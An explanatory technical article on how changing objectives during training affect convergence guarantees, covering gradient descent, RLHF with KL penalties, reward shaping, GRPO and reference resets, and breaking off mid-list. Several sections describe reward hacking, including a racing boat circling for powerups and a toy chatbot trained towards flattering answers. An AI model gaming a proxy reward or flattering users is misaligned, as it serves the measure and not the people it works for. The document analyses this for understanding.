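# Objectives that change during training: what happens to convergence guarantees and to reward hacking

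## Convergence guarantees and the fixed objective they assume

Training a machine-learning model means searching for values of its parameters, the numbers inside the model, that make a function called the objective small or large. The objective is called a loss when training should lower it and a reward when training should raise it, and a minus sign turns one into the other. Nearly all modern models learn by gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the objective fastest. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about where such a search ends up, but their proofs assume that the objective stays fixed. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, observe that almost all of the literature on optimising from noisy measurements assumes a function that does not change during the run.

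Developers of AI systems routinely violate the assumption that the objective stays fixed. They retrain the reward model, add a penalty partway through training or reweight the terms. The people whose judgements inform the reward also change their minds. How these changes affect each convergence guarantee depends on which step of its proof fails when the objective changes.

### Gradient descent

Write x for the parameters and f for the loss. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of f at x, one for each parameter, and it points uphill. Gradient descent steps the other way:

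xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ∇f(xₜ)

The number γ is the step size, or learning rate. For example, a model with a single parameter x might have the loss f(x) = (x − 3)², which is lowest at x = 3 and has gradient 2(x − 3). If training starts at x = 0 with γ = 0.1, the gradient is −6 and the first step moves x to 0.6. The second step moves it to 1.08 and the third to 1.464. Each step multiplies the distance to 3 by 0.8, so x is about 2.68 after ten steps and about 2.97 after twenty.

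Increasing the step size γ helps only up to a point. With γ = 1, the parameter alternates between 0 and 6 forever, and with any larger γ, the jumps grow.

### Smoothness and strong convexity

How large a step is safe, and how fast the distance shrinks, depends on how sharply the loss bends. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient never changes faster than L times the distance travelled:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y

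A loss is μ-strongly convex, for some μ > 0, if it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a parabola of curvature μ. For a differentiable loss this amounts to

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀ(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² for all x and y

Smoothness gives the matching upper bound, with L in place of μ. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) combines the two bounds to show that, at any point x, the loss lies between two parabolas that touch it there, a shallow one below and a steep one above. In the example the loss is itself a parabola, so L and μ are both 2.

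Smoothness limits how quickly the gradient can change near x, so a short enough step against the gradient always lowers the loss. Strong convexity rules out regions far from the minimum where the gradient is tiny and progress would stall. It also guarantees exactly one minimiser, written x⋆ below. Adding a positive multiple of ‖x‖² to any convex loss, as many engineers do to keep parameters small, makes the sum strongly convex.

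### The geometric rate

For a loss with both properties and a step size of at most 1/L, Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove that

‖xₜ − x⋆‖² ≤ (1 − γμ)ᵗ ‖x₀ − x⋆‖²

Geometric convergence here means that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Optimisation papers call this linear convergence. With γ = 1/L, the speed depends on the condition number, L/μ. If L/μ is 100, cutting the squared distance to a millionth of its starting value takes at most about 1,400 steps.

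One of their two proofs shows where the fixed objective comes in. Let T(x) = x − γ∇f(x) be the map that performs one step. The gradient vanishes at the minimiser x⋆, so T leaves x⋆ where it is. T also multiplies the distance between any two points by at most 1 − γμ. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the current parameters to x⋆ by at most 1 − γμ, and repeating this for t steps gives the rate.

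The step "apply it t times" requires a single function, because the map and its resting point must stay the same each time. Suppose the minimum in the example jumps from 3 to 5 after ten steps. The distance to the minimum rises from 0.32 to 2.32, although the parameter hasn't moved. The eleventh step still multiplies the distance by 0.8, but we can no longer multiply the factors from before and after the jump, because they refer to distances from different points.

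### Noisy gradients and shrinking steps

Hardly anyone training a large model computes the true gradient, because the loss is an average over an enormous amount of data. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient from a small random sample. These estimates are correct on average, but each one has some error. If each gradient in the running example has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and the step size stays at 0.1, x keeps fluctuating around 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Smaller steps reduce the fluctuation but make x approach 3 more slowly. The classical remedy is to start with large steps and shrink them over time.

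Convergence guarantees for stochastic gradient descent go back to *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), which considers an experimenter who chooses a level, runs a trial at that level and observes a random response. The average response rises or falls steadily with the level, but the experimenter does not know the exact relationship and wants to find the level at which the average equals a given value. Robbins and Monro gave a rule for choosing successive levels that converge in probability to the right one. Stochastic gradient descent is this rule with the gradient as the response and zero as the given value.

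The step sizes γₖ that now go by their names satisfy two conditions:

Σγₖ = ∞ and Σγₖ² < ∞

The first condition, that the step sizes sum to infinity, lets the parameters travel as far as they need to from any starting point. The second, that the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, keeps the accumulated variance of the noise finite. Steps of 1/(k + 1) meet both conditions, while constant steps fail the second and steps of 1/(k + 1)² fail the first. Weissmann credits Blum (1954) with proving that the original procedure converges with probability one under these conditions. For a smooth, strongly convex loss whose gradient noise has a variance that grows no faster than the loss, Weissmann shows that the parameters converge to x⋆ with probability one, but more slowly than at a geometric rate.

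This proof uses the fixed objective in two places. First, every random sample must come from one unchanging distribution so that the noisy gradients are, on average, gradients of the same function. Second, the proof tracks the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. In expectation, the gap after a step is at most the gap before it, slightly inflated, plus a noise term of order γₖ², minus a term proportional to γₖ and to the squared gradient. A theorem of Robbins and Siegmund derives convergence from these inequalities, but they can be linked only if the gap after step k equals the gap before step k + 1. Changing the loss between steps adds a jump to the gap, and the theorem allows added errors only if their sum over the whole run is finite. If the minimum moves late in training, the parameters are also slow to follow it because the steps have already shrunk.

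### Losses that are smooth and nothing more

The losses of neural networks are not convex, so for them the two guarantees above are mostly aspirational. Smoothness alone still gives something. With γ = 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(xₖ)‖²/(2L). The loss cannot fall below its lowest value f⋆, so the whole run has only f(x₀) − f⋆ to spend on these drops. Adding them up over K steps gives

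average of ‖∇f(xₖ)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x₀) − f⋆)/K

Over a long run, the gradient must therefore be small on average. With noisy gradients and step sizes that shrink like 1/√k, the smallest expected squared gradient norm over the first K steps still falls roughly as log K/√K.

This guarantee is much weaker than the other two. A stationary point, where the gradient is zero, may be the best setting, a mediocre local minimum, or a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The bound also does not imply that the parameters converge. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, an intermediate assumption, requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the gap between the current loss and the lowest one. It restores a geometric rate for the loss without requiring convexity. Garrigos and Gower give x² + 3 sin²x as an example of a non-convex function that satisfies it, but they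 warn that the condition is strong because it implies that every stationary point is a global minimum.

The sum in this proof is a telescope:

[f(x₀) − f(x₁)] + [f(x₁) − f(x₂)] + …

The middle terms cancel provided f(x₁) has the same value at the end of the first step and the start of the second. If the loss changes from f₀ to f₁ in between, the difference f₁(x₁) − f₀(x₁) stays in the sum, and a positive difference adds loss that later steps can remove. These additions can continue indefinitely. Suppose the minimum in the one-parameter example alternates between 3 and −3 at every step, again with γ = 0.1. The parameter ends up alternating between −1/3 and 1/3, where the gradient at every step has size 6.7, up from 6 at the start. Each step lowers the current loss, but the average gradient size never shrinks.

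### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

For language models, the objective that changes most often is a learned one. The model under training is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output. In reinforcement learning, each output the policy produces gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A chatbot's output is a response to a prompt, and there is no formula for a good response. So developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. They then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

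Developers usually add a term that keeps the policy near a reference policy π₀, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and its scores mean less and less as the policy moves outside that range. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which sums over all responses y and is zero only when the two policies agree. For a given prompt, with r(y) for the score of a response and β for the strength of the penalty, the policy is to maximise

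J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

This problem has an exact solution:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To check it, substitute π⋆ back in and rearrange, which gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π⋆). Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when that term is zero, and that happens only at π = π⋆.

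Suppose there are two possible responses. The reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the plain answer 1 and the flattering one 3. With β = 1, the optimal policy flatters 45% of the time. This rises to 86% with β = 0.5 and falls to 23% with β = 2. The penalty weakens the effect of the flattering answer's higher score but doesn't correct the score.

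The formula describes perfect optimisation over probabilities, where J has a single peak. Actual training adjusts a network's weights, and J is not concave in those weights (concavity is the counterpart of convexity when maximising). In general, only the small-average-gradient guarantee still applies, and only if J is smooth in the weights.

The policy learns from its own responses, so the data change at every step, but J stays fixed as long as the reward model, the reference policy, β and the mix of prompts do not change. The same weights then have the same value of J at the first step and the last, and gradient estimates from fresh responses can still be correct on average. Retraining the reward model or adjusting β replaces J with a different function.

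### Proxies, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

The reward model is a proxy, a computable objective that stands in for the intended objective. The intended objective is what the designers actually want, and they usually cannot compute it during training. The two objectives can diverge. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a boat-racing game whose designers wanted the boat to race, but whose score rewarded collecting "powerups". Training raised the score by teaching the boat to spin in circles collecting powerups instead of following the track.

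Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the intended objective, or that damage it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe it as occurring when an objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. Skalse and colleagues formally define a proxy and a true reward as "hackable" if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

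That second proxy is safe only because the robot has so few choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, two reward functions can avoid all reversals only if they rank policies identically or one of them is constant. The result is conservative, as they acknowledge. It shows that a harmful improvement exists among the policies, but not that training will find it.

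Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the older and looser observation that optimising a proxy measure tends to produce perverse results. It also applies outside machine learning. For example, universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

Convergence theorems address whether training reaches the proxy's optimum, not whether anyone wants that optimum. Amodei and colleagues note that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". If circling maximises the boat's score, a convergence proof would guarantee that the boat keeps circling. Hacking can also occur before convergence, since a policy can pick up a bad habit that raises the proxy long before it gets near the best score.

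Changing the objective during training can set back convergence even when the new objective is better. Suppose the developers of the flattering chatbot notice the problem mid-run and retrain the reward model, so that flattery now scores 0 instead of 3. With β = 1, the share of flattering answers at the optimum drops from 45% to 4%. The guarantee for the old objective no longer applies and the policy is suddenly further from its target, but the new target is better.

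## Which changes to an objective alter what training converges to

Retraining the chatbot's reward model reduced the optimal share of flattering answers from 45% to 4%. Many other changes to an objective leave the optimum unchanged, and a few routine ones move it without changing the reward.

Jₜ is the objective at training step t, as a function of the parameters. The objective changes after step t if Jₜ and Jₜ₊₁ differ for at least one setting of the parameters. By this definition, changing the step size or sampling a new batch of responses from the policy does not change the objective. A change preserves the optimum if exactly the same settings are best under Jₜ and Jₜ₊₁.

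Adding 10 to the loss (x − 3)² leaves its gradient unchanged, so gradient descent takes the same steps as before. Multiplying the loss by 10 keeps the minimum at 3 but makes every gradient ten times as steep. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent converges to 3 on the original loss, but on the multiplied loss, starting from x = 0, it alternates between 0 and 6. Replacing the loss with (x − 5)² moves the minimum to 5. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) measures drift by how far the minimiser moves from one step to the next. By that measure, adding 10 or multiplying by 10 causes no drift, while switching to (x − 5)² causes a drift of 2.

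Two objectives can share an optimum but rank other policies differently. In their work on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent only if they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose a reward model scores three answers 3, 2 and 1, and a new one scores them 3, 1 and 2. The first answer is still the best, but a policy that rarely produces it now moves towards the third answer instead of the second. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order, not only the optimum, because reinforcement learning often stops short of the global optimum.

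### Constants that depend only on the prompt

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two rewards have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty if their difference depends only on the prompt. In the formula for π⋆, adding c to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies both exp(r/β) and the normalising factor Z by exp(c/β), which cancels. If the chatbot's answers score 6 and 8 instead of 1 and 3, the optimal policy still flatters 45% of the time. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the average score rises by exactly c under every policy and the gradient doesn't change either.

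Human comparisons do not determine these constants. Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A constant added to both scores cancels, so two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt fit the same comparisons equally well, and swapping one for the other mid-run does no harm.

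Some algorithms use this freedom. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, 16 in this case, and subtracts the group's average score from each one. The average moves as the policy improves, but GRPO subtracts the same number from all 16 scores, so the subtraction cannot favour one response over another. A bonus for long responses would favour some over others because it depends on the response.

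### Sampling from a fixed mixture

A training run can use a different loss at every step and still have one fixed objective. If each step follows the gradient of a loss drawn at random from several, with fixed probabilities, the expected gradient is the gradient of the losses' average, weighted by those probabilities. That weighted average is the objective. The differences between draws are noise, which the decreasing step sizes of Robbins and Monro can average out.

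For example, let a fair coin decide at each step whether the loss is (x − 3)² or (x + 3)². Their average is x² + 9, which is lowest at 0. With a constant step size of 0.1, x eventually fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and with suitably shrinking steps it converges to 0. The guarantee holds even though 0 minimizes neither loss. Whether mixing flawed proxies also removes their flaws is a separate question. If the coin is biased so that (x − 3)² comes up three times in four, the objective changes and its minimum moves to 1.5.

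In DeepSeek-R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, rules checked the answers to mathematics and coding problems, while reward models scored general requests. The developers included the general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, so the objective changed abruptly at step 1,300. Sampling from a fixed mix of all the prompts throughout would have kept a single objective. They kept the final phase short because they had found that longer training on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking.

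### Potential-based shaping

In many tasks the reward arrives only after a long series of actions. A robot in a maze may wander for hours before it reaches the exit and learns anything, so designers add small rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These added rewards can easily change which behavior is optimal. If the robot gains a point for each step towards the exit and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points forever by moving back and forth, much as the racing boat circled for powerups.

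Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping without this defect. Give each state s, meaning each situation the robot can be in, a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, add the reward

F(s, s′) = δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here δ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. (The usual symbol is γ, which already stands for the step size.) Take δ = 1 and let the potential be minus the distance to the exit. A step closer earns 1 and a step back costs 1, so pacing gains nothing. Over a whole route the shaping rewards telescope:

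[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

If every end state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no policy can influence where it starts. Shaping then adds a constant for each starting state, which is harmless for the same reason as adding a constant for each prompt. The condition on end states is necessary because, in a maze with two exits whose potentials are 10 and 0, the robot would earn 10 more for choosing the first exit.

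Many learning programs store a Q-value for each state and action, which is an estimate of the total future reward after taking that action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a program with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose Q-values start out higher by the potential Φ(s). A fixed potential therefore changes where learning starts but not its goal.

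Ng and colleagues also show that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping and positive linear transformations may make the learned policy suboptimal, unless the designers can assume more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens their results on when potential-based shaping is the only additive change that always preserves the optimal policies.

The telescoping seems to require a potential that stays fixed, and some researchers believed that the potential had to settle before the learner could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it need not. The shaping reward only has to use each state's potential at the time of the visit:

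F = δΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time of arrival at s and t′ the time of arrival at s′. With δ = 1, the learner receives a state's potential on arrival and pays the same number back on leaving, even if the potential has changed in between. If the program looked up the potential again on departure and it had risen from 2 to 7, the learner would lose 5 for having visited that state, and the optimum could move.

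Devlin and Kudenko tested the result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of -1, and reaching the exit gave 100. In one version, a state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every visit. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the state's distance from the exit, which encouraged the learner to move away from the exit. Neither potential settled. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 attempts each, the shaped learners still found the 41-step route, though they took longer to find it than the unshaped learner. These learners stored a separate value for every state and action, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a neural network would learn with such noise.

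In a second experiment, two learners played a coordination game. Matching choices earned 10, mismatched choices lost 10, and a safe option earned 5. Without shaping, the pair played the best joint policy less than 10% of the time, and with random shaping they played it more often. Shaping changed which equilibrium the learners reached, even though it left the game's equilibria (the joint policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone) the same. Training a neural network can also end at many stationary points, so a change that preserves the optimum may still alter the outcome of a run.

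### Multiplying the reward

Multiplying every score by a positive number c leaves the best response best. Without a KL penalty, the optimum therefore stays where it was. With a penalty,

Σ π(y) c r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀) = c [Σ π(y) r(y) − (β/c) KL(π‖π₀)]

The c outside the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by c. Doubling the chatbot's scores at β = 1 raises the optimal share of flattering answers from 45% to 86%, as halving β did.

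Skalse and colleagues establish the general version in their paper on invariance. If the policy only has to maximise reward, shaping, positive scaling and many other changes leave the optimum the same. For instance, if flattery was already the best choice, lowering the plain answer's score from 1 to −100 doesn't change the optimal policy. They also study policies that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference that picks every action equally often. These policies stay the same under shaping and under changes that keep each action's expected reward the same, but not under scaling. Lowering the plain answer's score to −100 also changes them, and with β = 1 it raises the chatbot's share of flattery from 45% to almost 100%.

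The scale of the reward can change without anyone intending it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2 between two scores means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and a gap of 4 means 98%. If developers replace hurried annotators with careful ones who agree with each other more, the retrained reward model may rank every answer as before but with score gaps twice as large. This has the same effect on the policy's optimum as halving β, so developers who want to keep the old optimum would have to double β.

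GRPO rescales rewards by design, subtracting the mean from each group's scores and dividing by their standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) notes that such scaling is perhaps less common in reinforcement learning. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. When the policy gets half its answers to a prompt right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the rewards. At 99% right, it is about 0.1, so the rewards grow tenfold. The policy's improvement has therefore made the penalty on that prompt five times weaker relative to the reward, even though β is unchanged.

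Without a KL penalty, the scale of the reward affects the size of the steps but not the optimum. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that in domains such as mathematics, a weak KL penalty, or none, can improve performance.

### New data under the same formula

Training minimises the average of a loss formula over some data, so the objective depends on both the formula and the data distribution. With the loss (x − z)² for a data point z, the best x is the mean of the data. If that mean changes from 3 to 5, the best x also moves from 3 to 5, even though the formula has not changed.

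A reward model's objective depends on the policy because the reward model learns from pairs of responses that a policy generated. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the reward model's loss as a function of both its own parameters and the policy that produced the pairs. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy changes the reward model's objective, and retraining the reward model then changes the policy's objective.

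Changing the mix of prompts may matter less. The formula for π⋆ applies to each prompt separately, so doubling the share of coding prompts does not change the ideal response to any prompt. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. If those weights cannot produce the ideal response to every prompt, the mix determines how training trades off performance on some prompts against others.

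### Resetting the reference policy

The reference policy in the KL penalty can change during a run. *DeepSeek-R1* reports replacing it with the latest policy every 400 steps, including in the 10,400-step run of a sister model, R1-Zero. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that as training goes on, the KL term increasingly dominates the loss and the updates shrink. Resetting the reference to a recent snapshot of the policy lets improvement continue.

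Neither the reward nor β changes at a reset, but the optimum does. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. After the first round, the policy is

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "equal up to the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one". The second round uses π₁ as its reference, so it ends at π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β), which is π₀ exp(2r/β) up to that factor. After k rounds,

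πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

This is the optimum of the original problem with β/k in place of β. At the end of a round, the gradients of the reward and the penalty cancel. Moving the reference to the current policy makes the penalty's gradient zero, so the reward's gradient moves the policy further.

The table shows two cases with β = 1. In the first, the original reference gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1, so each round multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e, about 2.7. The second is the chatbot with its original scores.

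| Rounds completed | Single-round β with the same optimum | Odds of the higher-scoring answer | Chatbot's share of flattering answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1:1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7:1 | 45% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 7.4:1 | 86% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 20:1 | 98% |

Developers who watched only the penalty would miss how far the policy had moved from the original reference. In the two-answer case, the policy after round three has a KL divergence of 0.03 from its latest reference and 0.50 from the original. With further resets, the policy approaches the limit of β going to zero. In that limit, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference supports, including any that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

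If developers also retrain the reward model between rounds, the exponents add, and after k rounds the policy is proportional to π₀ exp((r₁ + … + rₖ)/β). An error in an early reward model therefore remains in the sum after later models correct it. Suppose the chatbot completes one round with the flawed reward model, and the developers then reset the reference and correct the score for flattery to 0. The next round ends with 23% flattering answers, compared with 4% if they had kept the original reference. Raising β at each reset limits how much the resets weaken the penalty in total. If β starts at 1 and doubles every round under an unchanged reward, the combined effect never exceeds that of a single round with β = 1/2.

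Real rounds do not converge, which limits what the formula can predict. DeepSeek used a KL coefficient of 0.001. If a correct answer earns 1 more than a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰ in the first round alone, far more than 400 steps of training can achieve. Resets in such a run change the path of training far more than they change its theoretical optimum. Ackermann and colleagues point out that, if earlier rounds converged, round i has the same optimum as training with the first reference and β/i. Yet in their experiments, resets did better than lowering β on that schedule. They attribute this to resets leading training to flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate.

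### Speed, duration and cause

A change that moves the optimum may be abrupt, like the addition of preference rewards at step 1,300 of DeepSeek-R1's last stage, or gradual, like a slow shift in annotators' tastes. If the objective stays fixed after an abrupt change, the usual theorem applies again, starting from the current parameters. For example, after the earlier jump of the minimum from 3 to 5, nine more steps bring x as close to its target as it was before the jump. A gradual change moves the optimum only a little at a time, but no stretch of training has a fixed target.

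Even a temporary change to the objective can alter what training converges to. Developers might add a penalty on long responses for a thousand steps and then remove it. If the loss is strongly convex and the step size is small enough, the parameters would return to the original minimum. A neural network, whose loss is not convex, may have settled near a different stationary point while the penalty was in place, and may stay there after it is removed.

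Finally, a change may come from outside or from the model itself. Cutler and colleagues distinguish drift that happens over time, independently of the learner, from drift that the learner's own decisions cause. For example, a lender's approvals may alter the credit scores in its model's next training data. Their framework allows both at once by letting the data distribution depend on time and on the current parameters. Resetting the reference is also a mixed case, since developers set the schedule but the model supplies each new reference. When the model causes the drift, each step towards the minimum can also move the minimum. Cutler and colleagues therefore track an equilibrium instead, meaning parameters that are best for the data they produce.

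## How closely gradient descent follows a moving minimum

If the minimum of a loss moves at every step, gradient descent never settles on it but may stay close to it. The tracking error is the distance between the current parameters and the current minimiser. Dupač (1965), in *A Dynamic Stochastic Approximation Method*, studied production processes whose best setting moves during the search for it. According to Cutler and colleagues, most later work on tracking dealt with squared-error losses. Their own bound on the tracking error covers strongly convex losses in general. They suspect the bound was already known but could not find a precise reference.

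### The tracking-error bound

Let fₜ be the loss at step t and xₜ⋆ its minimiser. At each step, the parameters move against a noisy gradient of fₜ, and then the loss changes to fₜ₊₁. Suppose every fₜ is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, with the same L and μ throughout. For a constant step size γ of at most 1/(2L), Cutler and colleagues prove that

E‖xₜ − xₜ⋆‖² ≤ (1 − μγ)ᵗ ‖x₀ − x₀⋆‖² + 2[γσ²/μ + (Δ/(μγ))²]

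Here E means the average over all the randomness in the run. The noise level σ² is an upper bound on the average squared error of a gradient estimate, and Δ² is an upper bound on the average squared distance that the minimiser moves in one step. (Papers on tracking often write η for the step size.)

The first term comes from the starting distance and shrinks geometrically, as it does for a fixed loss. The noise term γσ²/μ and the drift term (Δ/(μγ))² do not depend on t, so they do not shrink as training continues.

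To see where the drift term comes from, ignore the noise for a moment. A gradient step multiplies the distance to the current minimiser by at most 1 − μγ. Once the minimum moves, we can no longer simply multiply these factors together, but we can add the length of each move to the distance. If dₜ is the distance before step t and the minimiser moves by at most Δ each time, then

dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − μγ)dₜ + Δ

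Each addition of Δ shrinks at every later step, so together the additions never exceed

Δ[1 + (1 − μγ) + (1 − μγ)² + …] = Δ/(μγ)

The square of this is the drift term. Each step also multiplies the gradient's error by γ, so noise adds about γ²σ² to the average squared distance. Later steps shrink these additions too, so their sum is at most γ²σ²/(μγ) = γσ²/μ. The factor of 2 in the bound comes from looser inequalities that the full proof needs to handle noise and drift together.

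A larger step size increases the noise term and reduces the drift term. Small steps average over many gradients, which cancels much of the noise, but most of those gradients belong to losses that have since changed. Large steps rely on the most recent gradients and pass on more of their noise. Since both terms are positive at every step size, no choice of γ removes the error. Their sum is smallest at

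γ⋆ = (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3)

as long as this is no larger than 1/(2L). The squared error is then proportional to (Δσ²/μ²)^(2/3). If the minimum moves eight times more slowly, the best step size and the squared error both fall to a quarter.

### An example with one parameter

Take the loss fₜ(x) = ½(x − mₜ)², whose minimum mₜ moves up by Δ = 0.01 at every step. The gradient is x − mₜ, so μ and L are both 1. Each gradient estimate has an independent error zₜ with mean 0 and variance σ² = 1. Writing eₜ for xₜ − mₜ, one step gives

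eₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)eₜ − γzₜ − Δ

After many steps, the average of e stops changing. Setting the averages on both sides equal gives −Δ/γ, so x trails the minimum by Δ/γ on average. The variance v also settles, at the value where v = (1 − γ)²v + γ²σ², which is γσ²/(2 − γ). Adding the squared lag to the variance gives the steady mean squared error:

Δ²/γ² + γσ²/(2 − γ)

| Step size γ | Average lag | Squared lag | Variance from noise | Mean squared error |
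| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.015 | 0.126 |
| 0.072 | 0.14 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.057 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.111 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.334 |

The best step size is about 0.072. Even with that step size, x is typically about 0.24 from the minimum, a distance that the minimum covers in 24 steps. Halving the step size raises the squared error by about 70% and doubling it raises the error by about 45%, so a rough estimate is good enough for many purposes.

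At a step size of γ = 0.072, the general bound allows a squared error of 0.18, about three times the exact value of 0.057. The bound's formula for the best step size gives 0.058 instead of 0.072, but using 0.058 would raise the true squared error only to 0.059.

Cutler and colleagues also checked their bounds in simulations. In one, they fitted a classifier to 200 labelled examples while one randomly chosen label flipped at every step. Over 100 runs of 600 steps, the errors stayed within the bounds. They report that across their simulations the bounds depended correctly on the step size, the noise and the drift. The data were synthetic and met the assumptions of the theorems, so these results support the mathematics but are not evidence that it applies to neural networks.

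### Why shrinking steps fail

With a fixed minimum, the step size 1/t works very well in this example. After step t, x is the average of the t noisy readings of the minimum so far, so its variance falls to 1/t.

When the minimum moves, the same average includes readings from its whole path, so x stays near the midpoint of that path. The lag is about half the distance the minimum has travelled. After 1,000 steps, the minimum has moved by 10 and x is about 5 behind. The noise in x then has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so nearly all of the error comes from the lag.

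This failure takes a while to appear. After 27 steps, the mean squared error is 0.057, equal to the lowest long-run error that any constant step size achieves. It then rises to 0.27 after 100 steps and to 25 after 1,000.

Shrinking the steps more slowly only delays the problem. With steps of 1/√t, the lag is about 0.01 × √t, which is 0.3 after 1,000 steps and 10 after a million. Both schedules have steps that sum to infinity, as Robbins and Monro required, but to keep up with a moving minimum, the parameters must also move 0.01 at every step. The gradient is large enough for this only when the lag reaches about Δ/(μγ), which grows without limit as γ goes to zero. Shrinking steps can still work if the drift shrinks faster than they do, for example because developers make smaller and smaller revisions to a reward.

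### High and low drift relative to noise

The formula for γ⋆ can give a value above 1/(2L), the largest step size that the theorem allows. This happens when

Δ/σ > √(μ/(16L³))

In what Cutler and colleagues call the high drift-to-noise regime, the minimum moves so fast relative to the noise that averaging over old gradients adds more error from drift than it removes from noise. The best permitted step size is then 1/(2L), which is of the same order as the best step size without noise. Training can use this step size throughout.

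In the one-parameter example the threshold is 0.25, so a drift of 0.01 per step is well within the low drift-to-noise regime. The best long-run step size in this regime is too small for the beginning of the run. If x starts 10 away from the minimum, with γ = 0.058 it takes about 60 steps before the starting distance adds less than 0.06 to the squared error. With γ = 0.5 it takes 6 steps, but the noise keeps the squared error at 0.33.

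Cutler and colleagues therefore start with a step size of 1/(2L) and lower it in stages. Each new step size is halfway between the previous one and γ⋆, and each stage after the first lasts long enough to cut the error remaining from the previous stage to at most a quarter of its size. In the example, the step sizes are about 0.5, 0.28, 0.17, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.07, approaching γ⋆ at 0.058. The schedule doesn't go below γ⋆ because a smaller step size would increase the drift term by more than it would reduce the noise term.

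Up to constant factors, the time needed to get close to the lowest possible error is

- (1/(μγ⋆)) × log(D/ℰ) with the constant step size γ⋆
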